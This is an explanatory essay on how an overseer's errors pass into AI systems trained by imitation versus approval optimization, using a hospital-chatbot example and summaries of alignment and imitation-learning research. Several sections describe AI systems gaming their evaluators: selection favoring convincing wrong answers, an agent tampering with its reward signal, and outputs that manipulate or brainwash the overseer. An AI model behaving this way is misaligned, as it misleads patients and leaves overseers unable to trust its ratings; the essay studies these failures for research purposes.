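# How an Overseer's Mistakes Spread When AI Copies the Overseer and When It Seeks the Overseer's Approval

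## Two ways to learn from a fallible person

An AI system can learn a task from a person through imitation, by copying what the person does, or through approval optimization, by producing whatever the person rates highly. Approval optimization includes any training or selection that pushes a system's outputs toward higher ratings. The overseer is the person or group whose behavior or judgment trains the system. Both methods pass on the overseer's mistakes. A faithful copy repeats them at roughly the overseer's own rate, while approval optimization increases the frequency of mistakes that the overseer fails to notice when rating.

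Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. It has a language model that already writes fluent text, and a doctor with some hours to spare. She can spend that time writing answers or grading the model's.

### Copying the doctor's answers

If the doctor writes the answers, she is the demonstrator. She answers a few thousand patients' questions, and the developers train the model on the pairs of question and answer. A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training makes the pieces the doctor wrote more probable. The policy, π, gives the probability π(y|x) that the model answers question x with y. Training maximizes the sum of log π(y|x) over all the doctor's answers.

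That sum doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. If the doctor gives the wrong dose in 5 out of 100 answers about some drug, the policy that fits her best also gives it in 5 out of 100. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the general point that human demonstrators act inconsistently or worse than they could, and that even a perfect imitator reproduces this.

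The simplest form of imitation is called behavior cloning, or supervised fine-tuning when the system is a language model. It is more common than either name suggests. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who labeled the pictures and translation systems copy translators.

### Optimizing for the doctor's ratings

If the doctor grades, she acts as the evaluator. The model writes two answers to the same question and she picks the better one. From some thousands of such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how she would choose. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns scores into predictions:

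P(doctor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than another wins about 73 percent of the time. In the last stage, the chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

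*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the initial imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In a setup like this, the doctor need not read any of the answers in the final stage. Her judgment affects that stage only through the reward model, which can score answers wrongly where she would not. Her choices also only compare answers. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer is often just the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong.

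A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The system draws N answers to a question and returns the one that scores highest. N measures the optimization pressure, which is how hard the procedure pushes toward higher ratings, and there is no pressure when N = 1.

Developers usually want to know how far this pushing has moved the system from where it started, and for that they use the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

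KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose the original chatbot tells patients with a certain symptom to come in today 90 percent of the time and to wait a week 10 percent of the time. If training changes this to 50–50, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.51. If the new chatbot always tells them to wait, the divergence is about 2.3. If it sometimes gives an answer that the old one never gave, the divergence is infinite. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it appears among the N draws, so selection raises an answer's probability at most N-fold, and the divergence cannot exceed ln N, or about 2.8 for N = 16.

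In reinforcement learning, developers typically subtract a penalty from the score, so that the system maximizes

average r − β · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its start. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a question of how to spend a "KL budget". The budget limits movement of every kind, toward good answers as much as bad ones, so a small divergence does not by itself mean few new errors. Imitation uses the same quantity differently: making the doctor's answers as probable as possible amounts to minimizing the divergence between her distribution of answers and the model's.

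### Mistakes in doing and mistakes in judging

The doctor can go wrong at either job, and in several ways.

| Mistake | When she writes | When she rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Types 50 mg for 5 mg, once | Clicks on the wrong answer |
| Systematic error | Always follows an outdated guideline | Always marks down answers that depart from it |
| Gap in knowledge | Leaves out a drug interaction she has never heard of | Passes an answer that leaves it out |
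| Shortcut | Pastes in a stock paragraph | Skims, and rewards a confident tone |
| Deliberate dishonesty | Calls a side effect rarer than she knows it to be | Marks down truthful answers that embarrass the hospital |

These categories overlap. The first two describe how a mistake is distributed over many cases, and the other three describe where it comes from. A gap in knowledge, for example, usually produces a systematic error because it affects every question that depends on the missing knowledge. The distribution matters a good deal for training. Stray clicks largely cancel out when a reward model is fitted to thousands of comparisons. A rare typo survives in a copy that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, but disappears from one that always gives the most probable answer. Systematic errors neither cancel out nor disappear in these ways, and adding a second doctor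 who learned from the same outdated guideline does not reduce them. Real pools of overseers have this problem. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative or narrow groups of labelers among the limits of both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

A person's skill at writing answers can also differ from their skill at rating them. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A doctor who cannot recall a dose may still recognize a wrong one, and a hospital would do better to have her rate answers than write them. The reverse also happens. A doctor who looks up every dose when she writes may look up none when she rates, and approve a fluent answer that contains a wrong dose. Her ratings would then contain errors that her demonstrations do not. Training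 does not penalize an accepted error, which is a wrong output that the evaluator judges to be right. If the wrong output looks better to her than the correct one, training favors it.

So "judging is easier than doing" supports approval optimization only if it holds for the answers the evaluator will face. It may be true of ordinary answers but not of answers that a search picked because they score well.

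### Christiano's proposals and the replies

The comparison of the two methods' safety goes back largely to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was later the first author of the 2017 paper that established RLHF in its modern form. In 2014 he proposed "approval-directed agents". In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human named Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

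Christiano compared Arthur, an agent that seeks approval, with an agent that pursues a goal in the world. If the designers get the goal slightly wrong, a capable goal-pursuing agent works against them and has a reason to hide it. If Hugh, the overseer, rates actions carelessly, Arthur just acts carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. But Christiano also recognized that Hugh might rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and that an agent that maximizes his rating might find that action and take it.

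One reader suggested to Christiano that if a simulated Hugh were shown every possible course of action, the one he rated highest would be a description that brainwashes him into approving. Christiano answered that Hugh should rate single actions rather than long sequences, and should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the candidates. But he granted that even a dumb generator will eventually find actions on which Hugh's judgment fails if the search goes on long enough.

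Imitation involves no such search. Christiano acknowledged its appeal in *Against mimicry*: a system that does what it predicts its user would do will not devise a scheme that the user would not. But he thought the approach was seriously flawed, because a machine usually cannot copy a person exactly. His example is a person who stacks blocks in 3 seconds in 95 percent of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5 percent. The robot copying this person needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock over a pile just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, any nonzero probability that the robot does so makes its KL divergence from the person infinite. If the robot fails every time, the divergence is only ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The best mimic by this measure therefore always fails, which raises the error rate from 5 percent to 100 percent.

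This is an exception to the rule that copies preserve error rates. It requires a copier that lacks one of the demonstrator's abilities and a measure of similarity that gives no credit for near misses. One reader suggested a measure that counts slow stacking as close to fast stacking, which would solve the robot's problem. It is much less clear what such a measure would be for written medical advice. Christiano's own fallback was to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior, which reintroduces the evaluator.

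He then looked for a compromise. He wrote in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that approval suits weak systems that are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems strong enough to copy people well. Neither suits a system that can manipulate its user but cannot imitate her. For that case he described a game with a third player, Eva, an AI that tries to tell Hugh's work from Arthur's. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that passes for Arthur. If the game succeeds, Arthur ends up doing the task by a method they can both use. The game can't handle tasks that have no such method, such as moving when Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl.

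In a later forum exchange, one participant gave the sharpest statement of the worry about approval. If the overseer's evaluation has a security hole, this participant argued, standard reinforcement learning with enough computing power will eventually find an output that exploits it, reward that output, and so make it more common. On this view, early successes with learned rewards proved little, since the searches had been too weak to find the holes. Christiano offered two partial remedies, a KL constraint that keeps the policy near an attempted imitation, and the halfway scheme. He added that the holes need fixing anyway, because a competitive system has to search over actions when in use, whatever method trained it. The critic replied that a search directed by an overseer who knows the particular situation is probably safer than a blind search during training, and the exchange ended without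 settling the point.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on the 2014 proposal and formalizes part of the worry. It separates the approval that a person would really give to an action from the signal that reaches the learning algorithm. An agent that presses a button to raise its own score changes the signal but not the approval, and standard reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so. The proposed remedy is to draw two actions independently from the same policy, carry out one, ask the person about the other, and learn only from that answer. If tampering shifts all ratings in a situation by the same amount, the shift cancels out on average and the incentive to tamper disappears. The theory assumes that the person's real approval is accurate, so the method protects the doctor's ratings from interference but does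 not correct a wrong dose that she sincerely approves.

Both imitation and approval still have defenders. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a very capable system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and rejects all six. A participant in the forum thread *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a different concern, that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so copies of them are not either. On the approval side, Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, defends the intuition behind Christiano's proposal but rejects his methods for building such agents. If the overseer judges each plan by her current views, she will give a low score to a plan to brainwash her, because she objects to it now. But no person can judge millions of plans, so the agent needs a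 learned stand-in for her, and Byrnes asks what happens when the stand-in is wrong. He adds that the stand-in is limited to her knowledge and cannot assess an idea that she would not understand.

### Most models receive both kinds of training

The hospital could probably use both methods. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current recipes for language models as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization. The last of these trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model in the training loop. One common addition replaces the human judge with a program, which can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right.

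Each stage can also supply training data for the other. According to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), the developers of AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, first fine-tuned it on example answers. They then drew 32 answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected answers for further training. They suspected that the reward model favored answers that did not strictly follow the task's constraints, and attributed some declines in performance to this. In rejection sampling, a related technique, developers keep only the answers that score well and train the model to imitate them. This training step is pure imitation, but the demonstrations already include the errors the evaluator accepted. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore have come from a person who wrote it, a person who liked it, or both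 in turn.

### Detection, bounds and correction

How much an inherited mistake matters depends partly on whether anyone can find it. Finding one usually takes an audit, a check by a source better informed than the ordinary evaluator. For the hospital, that might be a pharmacologist with the current dosing tables. She can audit the doctor's written answers before training starts, but auditing the ratings is harder in advance because the answers that will exploit a weakness in the ratings may not exist yet.

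A bound is a ceiling on the error rate that someone can state before the system is used. For a copy, the natural candidate is the demonstrator's error rate plus an allowance for imperfect copying, and the block-stacking robot suggests that this allowance may need to be large. For a system that seeks approval, the ceiling must depend on both the evaluator and how hard the system optimizes for approval.

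Correction means removing an error once someone has found it. The developers can delete a bad demonstration or reverse a bad rating and train again. They then need to know whether the error is gone for good or whether the retrained model gives a different wrong answer that the overseer likes just as much.

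## A worked example: one overseer, two systems

Take the hospital's doctor again and give her some error rates. The numbers are invented and serve only to keep the arithmetic simple.

When the doctor writes answers to patients' questions, 70 percent are right, 25 percent are plainly wrong and 5 percent are wrong but convincing. She would catch a plainly wrong answer, such as one that gives an adult's dose for a child, if she reread it. A convincing error looks better to her than the right answer. For example, the right answer might be that the evidence is mixed and the patient should ring the pharmacy, while the convincing error names a drug and a dose without hedging. When she evaluates answers, she scores right ones 0.8, plainly wrong ones 0.2 and convincing errors 1.0.

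The hospital builds two systems. The first copies the doctor's answers. The second uses best-of-N, sampling N answers from that copy and returning the one the doctor rates highest. Both systems draw their answers from the same copy, so any difference between them comes from her ratings.

### The copy

With enough examples, the copy gives right, plainly wrong, and wrong but convincing answers as often as the doctor does. It is wrong 30 percent of the time, and longer training only brings it closer to that figure. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for groups: a model that exactly matches the average of several demonstrators, all equally likely to answer any given question, cannot do better than the best of them.

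The copy can get around this limit by always giving its most common answer. How much this helps depends on how the doctor's errors are spread across questions. If she answers every question correctly seven times in ten and errs at random otherwise, the right answer is always the most common and the copy's error rate drops to zero. If she always gets the same 30 percent of questions wrong and the rest right, the copy's error rate stays at 30 percent. A real doctor would be somewhere in between. If she always gets one question in ten wrong and errs on the others two times in nine, her overall error rate is still 30 percent, but the copy's is 10 percent.

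*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gain can be in favorable conditions. The researchers trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 percent of a set of invented facts. Answers drawn by ordinary sampling were about 20 percent accurate, while the model's most likely answers were more than 80 percent accurate. The experts' false beliefs canceled out because the experiment gave each expert different ones. The paper points out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions.

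Language models also share mistakes. When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

### Selecting by her ratings

Best-of-N returns a wrong answer in two situations. Either at least one of the N draws is a convincing error, which then beats everything else, or all N draws are plainly wrong and there is nothing better to return. The two cannot happen together, so their probabilities add:

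P(wrong) = (1 − 0.95^N) + 0.25^N

| Draws (N) | Returns a convincing error | Returns a plain error | Wrong in total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 14% | 2% | 16% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 56% | almost 0 | 56% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 96% | almost 0 | 96% | 0.99 |

Extra draws help at first because they reduce plain errors. A second draw cuts the chance that every draw is a plain error from 25 percent to about 6, and raises the chance of a convincing error by just under 5 points. By the third draw, hardly any plain errors are left. The fourth removes about 1 point of plain errors but adds more than 4 points of convincing ones, so it makes the system worse, as does every draw after it. At N = 7 the system's error rate is back to 30 percent, the same as the copy's.

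The average score keeps rising as N increases, so a developer who watched only the doctor's ratings would see steady improvement and have every reason to increase N further.

Rereading the answers wouldn't help her much either. Out of a hundred of the copy's answers, 30 are wrong, and she will recognize 25 of those. Out of a hundred answers from best-of-16, about 56 are wrong, and she will recognize practically none because selection has removed the errors she knows how to see, so finding the rest takes an audit.

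The same calculation works for any set of scores. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula that groups answers into score bands. For each band, it multiplies the chance that the highest-scoring draw lands there by the fraction of answers in the band that are right. As N grows, the system's accuracy approaches the accuracy of the top band. The doctor's top band contains only convincing errors, so her system's accuracy approaches zero.

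Reinforcement learning produces the same curve. When a KL penalty of weight β holds the system near the copy, the optimal system multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. With the doctor's scores, weakening the penalty at first reduces errors, and the system is wrong 16 percent of the time at β = 0.3. Weakening it further raises the error rate to 35 percent at β = 0.1 and 80 percent at β = 0.05. Only a tight limit on the divergence would prevent this, because a system that gives nothing but convincing errors has a divergence of only ln(1/0.05), or about 3, from the copy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, in general, both methods increase whatever is overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

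Researchers have seen the rise and fall in real systems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a network choose among many solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to incorrect solutions that the network rated highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on the same set of problems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found it in experiments that treated a large reward model's scores as the truth.

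The doctor's scores also follow the pattern that tends to produce this curve. She gives wrong answers 0.33 on average and right ones 0.8, but her scores for wrong answers vary far more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examined six real reward models on mathematics problems. All six scored right answers higher on average, and most gave wrong answers a wider spread of scores. As the number of draws grows, the winning answer depends less on the average scores and more on the extreme ones.

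### A better overseer

If a refresher course halves the errors in the doctor's own answers, a new copy is wrong 15 percent of the time instead of 30. The copy's error rate falls in proportion to the doctor's, regardless of how anyone uses the copy afterwards.

Suppose the course improves her rating instead. She still writes as before, but half of the convincing errors now strike her as plainly wrong. Convincing errors fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and plain errors rise from 25 percent to 27.5 percent.

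| Draws (N) | She misses all convincing errors | She catches half | She catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong |
| 3 | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| 16 | 56% | 33% | almost 0 |
| 64 | 96% | 80% | almost 0 |

Catching half of the convincing errors helps a good deal at N = 3, where the system now beats even the improved copy, but it only delays the failure. The error rate passes 30 percent at N = 15 instead of N = 7. In general, halving the convincing errors about doubles the number of draws it takes to do the same damage, so a hospital that responds to the better ratings by doubling N returns to about the same error rate as before. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a similar delay when one network learned to write wrong solutions that another would accept: as the second network improved, the first needed more and more training steps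 to find highly convincing ones.

If she catches every wrong answer, the system is wrong only when all N draws are wrong, which has probability 0.3^N. That is under 3 percent at N = 3 and about four in a billion at N = 16. The doctor's own answers are still wrong 30 percent of the time, and so are those of a copy that samples in proportion. A few fields have an evaluator this good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a proof checker in mathematics, which may fail to confirm a valid proof but never passes an invalid one.

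A second evaluator helps only if they catch the convincing errors that the first one misses. If a colleague gives those errors 0.2, the average of the two scores is 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 for a right answer. If the colleague also gives them 1.0, the average is still 1.0, and the hospital has paid for a second evaluator without fixing the problem. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

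### What the example assumes

The error rate approaches 100 percent as N grows only if the doctor prefers convincing errors to right answers. If she fails to notice the errors and gives them the same 0.8 as right answers, the top-scoring group contains 70 right answers for every 5 wrong ones. The error rate then falls as N grows and levels off at 5 in 75, or 6.7 percent. The same limit applies if she only passes or fails each answer and the system picks at random among those that pass.

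The floor can be much higher on hard questions. If the copy gets a question right only 1 time in 100 and produces a convincing error 5 times in 100, five out of six answers that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the general point that an answer is more likely to be a false pass if the model failed many times before it. Stroebl and colleagues studied this in programs checked by incomplete tests. When they penalized faulty programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computing.

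The example also assumes the same 70–25–5 mix on every question. Suppose instead that all the convincing errors fall on one question in ten, where they make up half of the copy's answers. They are still 5 percent of answers overall, but they can cause wrong answers on only that tenth of the questions. Best-of-N is then wrong about 10 percent of the time at N = 3 and stays there as N grows, well below the copy's 30 percent. On the affected tenth, it goes from 75 percent wrong to nearly 100. Selection by ratings therefore does the most harm when convincing errors are scattered thinly across many questions, whereas the copy that gives the most common answer gets rid of scattered errors and keeps concentrated ones.

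Real results look more like this uneven version. On problems that Yano and colleagues selected because extra draws did harm, accuracy with one reward model fell from about 16 percent at 32 draws to 4 percent at 8,192. Over all problems, it rose from 33 to 37 percent. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose among N possible movements using a deliberately flawed predictor. The robot succeeded at handing over a soda in 5 of 10 trials at N = 5 but in 1 of 10 at N = 75. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of flaw, safe completion still rose from 43.8 percent at N = 1 to 47 percent at N = 75, compared with 49.8 percent for a flawless predictor. An average can therefore rise while some tasks get much worse.

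The example also assumes that the doctor's ratings stay fixed, so she gives a convincing error 1.0 every time she sees it. A real doctor might grow suspicious when the same confident answer keeps coming back, or hear from a patient who took the wrong dose, and then lower her rating. A reward model fitted once to her earlier choices would not reflect that change.

Best-of-N can only choose from the answers the copy produces, so any convincing error it selects was already among them. If the copy never wrote a convincing error, the doctor's blind spot would do no harm at any N. Reinforcement learning offers less protection because it changes the policy and then samples from the changed policy. Over many rounds, it can reach answers that the doctor would almost never have written and that nobody has seen her rate.

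## Mathematical results on imitation: how far a copy falls short of its demonstrator

In the worked example, the copy reproduced the doctor's behavior exactly and each answer stood alone. Real copies are inexact, and many tasks take a long series of steps. A consultation can run to dozens of messages, and a language model writes even one message piece by piece. The mathematics of imitation concerns how much worse an inexact copy can do than its demonstrator over a whole task.

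The results are upper limits on the shortfall

J(π*) − J(π̂)

where π* is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ is the copy's policy, and J is the average total reward a policy earns over a task. The reward can be any measure of success, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The copy never sees it during training.

If the doctor diagnoses 70 percent of patients correctly and a theorem limits the shortfall to 2 percentage points, her copy gets at least 68 percent right. If she diagnoses only 20 percent correctly, the same theorem guarantees 18 percent. These results hold however good or bad the demonstrator is. They set only a minimum for the copy's performance, and copies sometimes outperform their demonstrators.

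### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that in the situations the demonstrator gets into, the copy picks a different action with probability ε. Suppose also that the task has T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

copy's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

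The square arises because the copy has learned only from situations the demonstrator encountered. If the doctor always asks about allergies first and the copy once forgets to, the conversation no longer resembles any the copy trained on. ε then no longer describes the copy's error rate, and the copy may get every remaining step wrong.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the calculation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A copy that is lost from then on fails at all T − t + 1 steps that remain. Adding this up over t gives the average number of failed steps. For a copy that departs from the doctor once in 100 steps:

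| Steps (T) | Failed steps if the copy recovers at once | Failed steps if it never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the failures of a copy that recovers and almost quadruples those of a copy that doesn't.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) later examined how much recovery helps, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the copy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Over T steps, the extra cost is then at most uTε. When a mistake is easy to correct, such as drifting toward the edge of a lane, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When recovery is impossible, such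 as after driving off a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps left. To get a low error rate in the copy's own situations, they proposed DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the situations the copy gets into.

### A limit that need not grow with length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that whether plain copying suits long tasks depends on how the copy is trained. For over a decade, many researchers had taken the T² result to mean that plain copying was unsuited to such tasks. The older analysis counts the steps on which copy and demonstrator differ. Foster, Block and Misra instead analyzed the logarithmic loss, the sum of log probabilities on which language models already train, which favors the policy that makes the demonstrator's whole runs most probable.

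For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

- R is the largest total reward that a run can earn.
- Π is the set of policies that training can choose among, and |Π| is the number of them.
- n is the number of complete runs the demonstrator provides.
- δ is the chance that an unlucky set of demonstrations makes the guarantee fail.

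The bound does not depend on the length of the task. If a consultation either succeeds or fails (R = 1), training chooses among a million policies, and the doctor provides 10,000 consultations, then with 99 percent confidence the copy's success rate is at most 1.5 percentage points below the doctor's, whether consultations last 10 messages or 1,000.

The proof uses the probability p that the copy and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a whole run. Under the same circumstances, their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so p is the same whether it is measured on the copy's runs or the demonstrator's. This removes the step in the older argument where errors multiplied. The copy can fall short only in runs with a disagreement, and by at most R in each, so its shortfall is at most R·p. Training on the logarithmic loss then reduces p in proportion to 1/n, regardless of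 the run's length.

The older result is still correct. If the copy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, p can be as high as Tε. If each step can earn one point, R is T, and R·p is again T²ε. But the error rate per step is no longer a fixed number. With the logarithmic loss, the limit on p is the same for n long runs as for n short ones, so the permitted error rate per step shrinks as runs get longer.

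The limit can still depend on T through R and ln|Π|. When every step earns a reward, R grows with T, and so does the limit. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with T too, and the limit is again quadratic in T. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for problems of this last kind, no method avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the demonstrator while learning. Language models apply the same network at every step, so they fall in the more favorable case, where ln|Π| does not grow with T.

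The formula is more useful for showing how the shortfall scales than for estimating its size in a large system. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln|Π| is about 11 billion, so the limit would be useless with fewer than about 90 billion demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also give versions with finer measures of complexity. For one simple family of policies with d adjustable numbers, the shortfall is roughly Rd/n.

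People rarely do exactly the same thing twice, and for a demonstrator who varies, the limit is weaker. Its main term becomes proportional to

√(σ² · ln(|Π|/δ) / n)

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect the reward. It can never exceed R². Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, where halving the earlier limit takes twice as many.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to copy others that had already learned a task. As runs got longer, the copy's shortfall did not grow for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow for a task where the network had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attributed this growth to the demonstrator, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings. Every copy had the same design as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's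 policy.

The theorem assumes that Π contains π*, a condition called realizability. Christiano's block-stacking robot violates this condition because it cannot stack blocks as fast as the person. If even the best policy in Π differs from the demonstrator on some fraction of steps, more data cannot remove that difference. Foster and colleagues show that, for training that counts mismatched steps, the resulting loss again grows with the length of the task. They recover a limit that does not depend on length only under a stricter measure of how closely the best policy in Π matches the demonstrator. A developer who trains on human demonstrations has no simple way to check either condition.

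### Demonstrators who slip

All of this concerns matching the demonstrator as she actually behaves, slips included. A hospital would rather have a copy of the doctor on a good day. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied how much harder that is. In their model, the learner sees a noisy demonstrator

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

At each step the demonstrator follows the clean policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. The learner aims to match π*.

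Even when the slip rate is low, most long runs contain at least one slip. If the doctor slips on 5 percent of steps, she completes 36 percent of 20-step runs without a slip, but only 0.6 percent of 100-step runs.

Suppose first that the learner has a fixed set of n recorded runs and even knows η and ν exactly. It can then look for the policy that, with the noise added, best explains the recordings. Sriraman and colleagues measure the result by D, the squared Hellinger distance between the runs the copy would produce and those the clean demonstrator would produce. D is 0 if the two produce the same runs equally often and 1 if they have no runs in common. For a consistent demonstrator, the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times R·D. Leaving out a constant factor, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

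D ≤ (1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−T−2) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The constant κ limits how much more probable the noise can make an action than the policies do, and κ = 1 is enough when all the policies are deterministic. The data requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps, T, because of the factor (1 − η)^(−T−2). With a 5 percent slip rate and κ = 1, the noise multiplies the data requirement by about 3 for 20 steps, 200 for 100 steps and 33,000 for 200 steps.

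They also prove that no method using recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Translated to a hospital, their example has two doctors who carry out the same 100-step procedure and differ only in the last step. Any earlier slip ends the procedure. To tell which doctor made the recordings, the learner needs runs with 99 clean steps, and only about one run in 160 has them. The example is extreme because most slips in ordinary work don't end the task. But the difficulty is real, since everything recorded after a slip shows how the doctor carries on from a mistake.

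The learner can avoid most of this problem by carrying out the task itself and asking the same fallible doctor at each step what she would do. Five percent of her answers are still wrong, but nobody acts on them, so a wrong answer at step 3 does not affect step 4. In the two-doctor example, the learner can complete the 99 steps the doctors share and ask at the last one. A few repetitions would be enough to tell the doctors apart.

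For known noise of any kind, Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm called NAIL whose average D after n attempts is, again leaving out a constant, at most

(T / (1 − η)) · √(ln|Π| / n)

The number of attempts needed then grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially. If the demonstrator is consistent apart from the slips, a second algorithm needs no knowledge of η or ν, and its limit does not depend on length at all:

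ln|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² · n)

Here α is an upper bound on the slip rate, and ρ is an upper bound on the share of the noise that falls on any one action. If the doctor slips at most 5 percent of the time and no single wrong action accounts for more than half of her slips, imitation needs only about 1.2 times as much data as it would without the noise.

This second guarantee requires α(1 + ρ) to be less than 1, or equivalently 1 − α > αρ, which ensures that at every step the right action is more common than any single wrong one. Mistakes scattered across many wrong actions satisfy this condition easily. If the doctor gives the same outdated dose 60 percent of the time, α is 0.6, ρ is 1 and the condition fails. Asking her more often would only give the learner more evidence for the outdated dose.

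Even a rare deviation can be ambiguous. If a doctor recommends one drug 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, she may be recommending the second drug by mistake, or she may be varying her advice on purpose. Sriraman and colleagues show that the two cases can produce identical data, so a learner needs an assumption from outside the data to tell them apart.

Querying also takes much of the demonstrator's time, because she has to comment on every step of every attempt. Foster and colleagues had proved that querying brings no general improvement over recordings when the demonstrator makes no slips and the learner can represent her. The reason to do the extra work is therefore that she does slip, or that one of the other assumptions fails.

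### Two experiments with noisy demonstrators

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas with neural networks as demonstrators. In the first task, a small network adds 31 digits between 0 and 6 and writes down the running total after each one, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The clean demonstrator made practically no errors. To make it noisy, the researchers replaced each total with a random digit 20 percent of the time, which sometimes gave the right answer by chance. After the first wrong total, they made every later one random. Only about 0.3 percent of the demonstrations were correct throughout.

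A network that copied 3 million of these demonstrations learned nothing useful. A practical version of NAIL trained networks to perfect accuracy by querying the same noisy demonstrator about the networks' own attempts. When the demonstrator was clean, networks learned fastest by ordinary copying. In some intermediate settings, a little noise helped the copy, perhaps because the demonstrations then included situations slightly off the correct path.

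Querying alone was not enough. Standard on-policy distillation, a common method for training language models, also gives the learner feedback on its own attempts, but it failed in the noisy setting too. It has the learner write those attempts by drawing at random from its probabilities, whereas the practical version of NAIL has the learner write its most probable next piece each time, which keeps more of its attempts free of errors. This mattered a great deal because one wrong total in an attempt made all later feedback random. The researchers chose that rule as a worst case, and a human demonstrator who noticed a wrong total could point it out.

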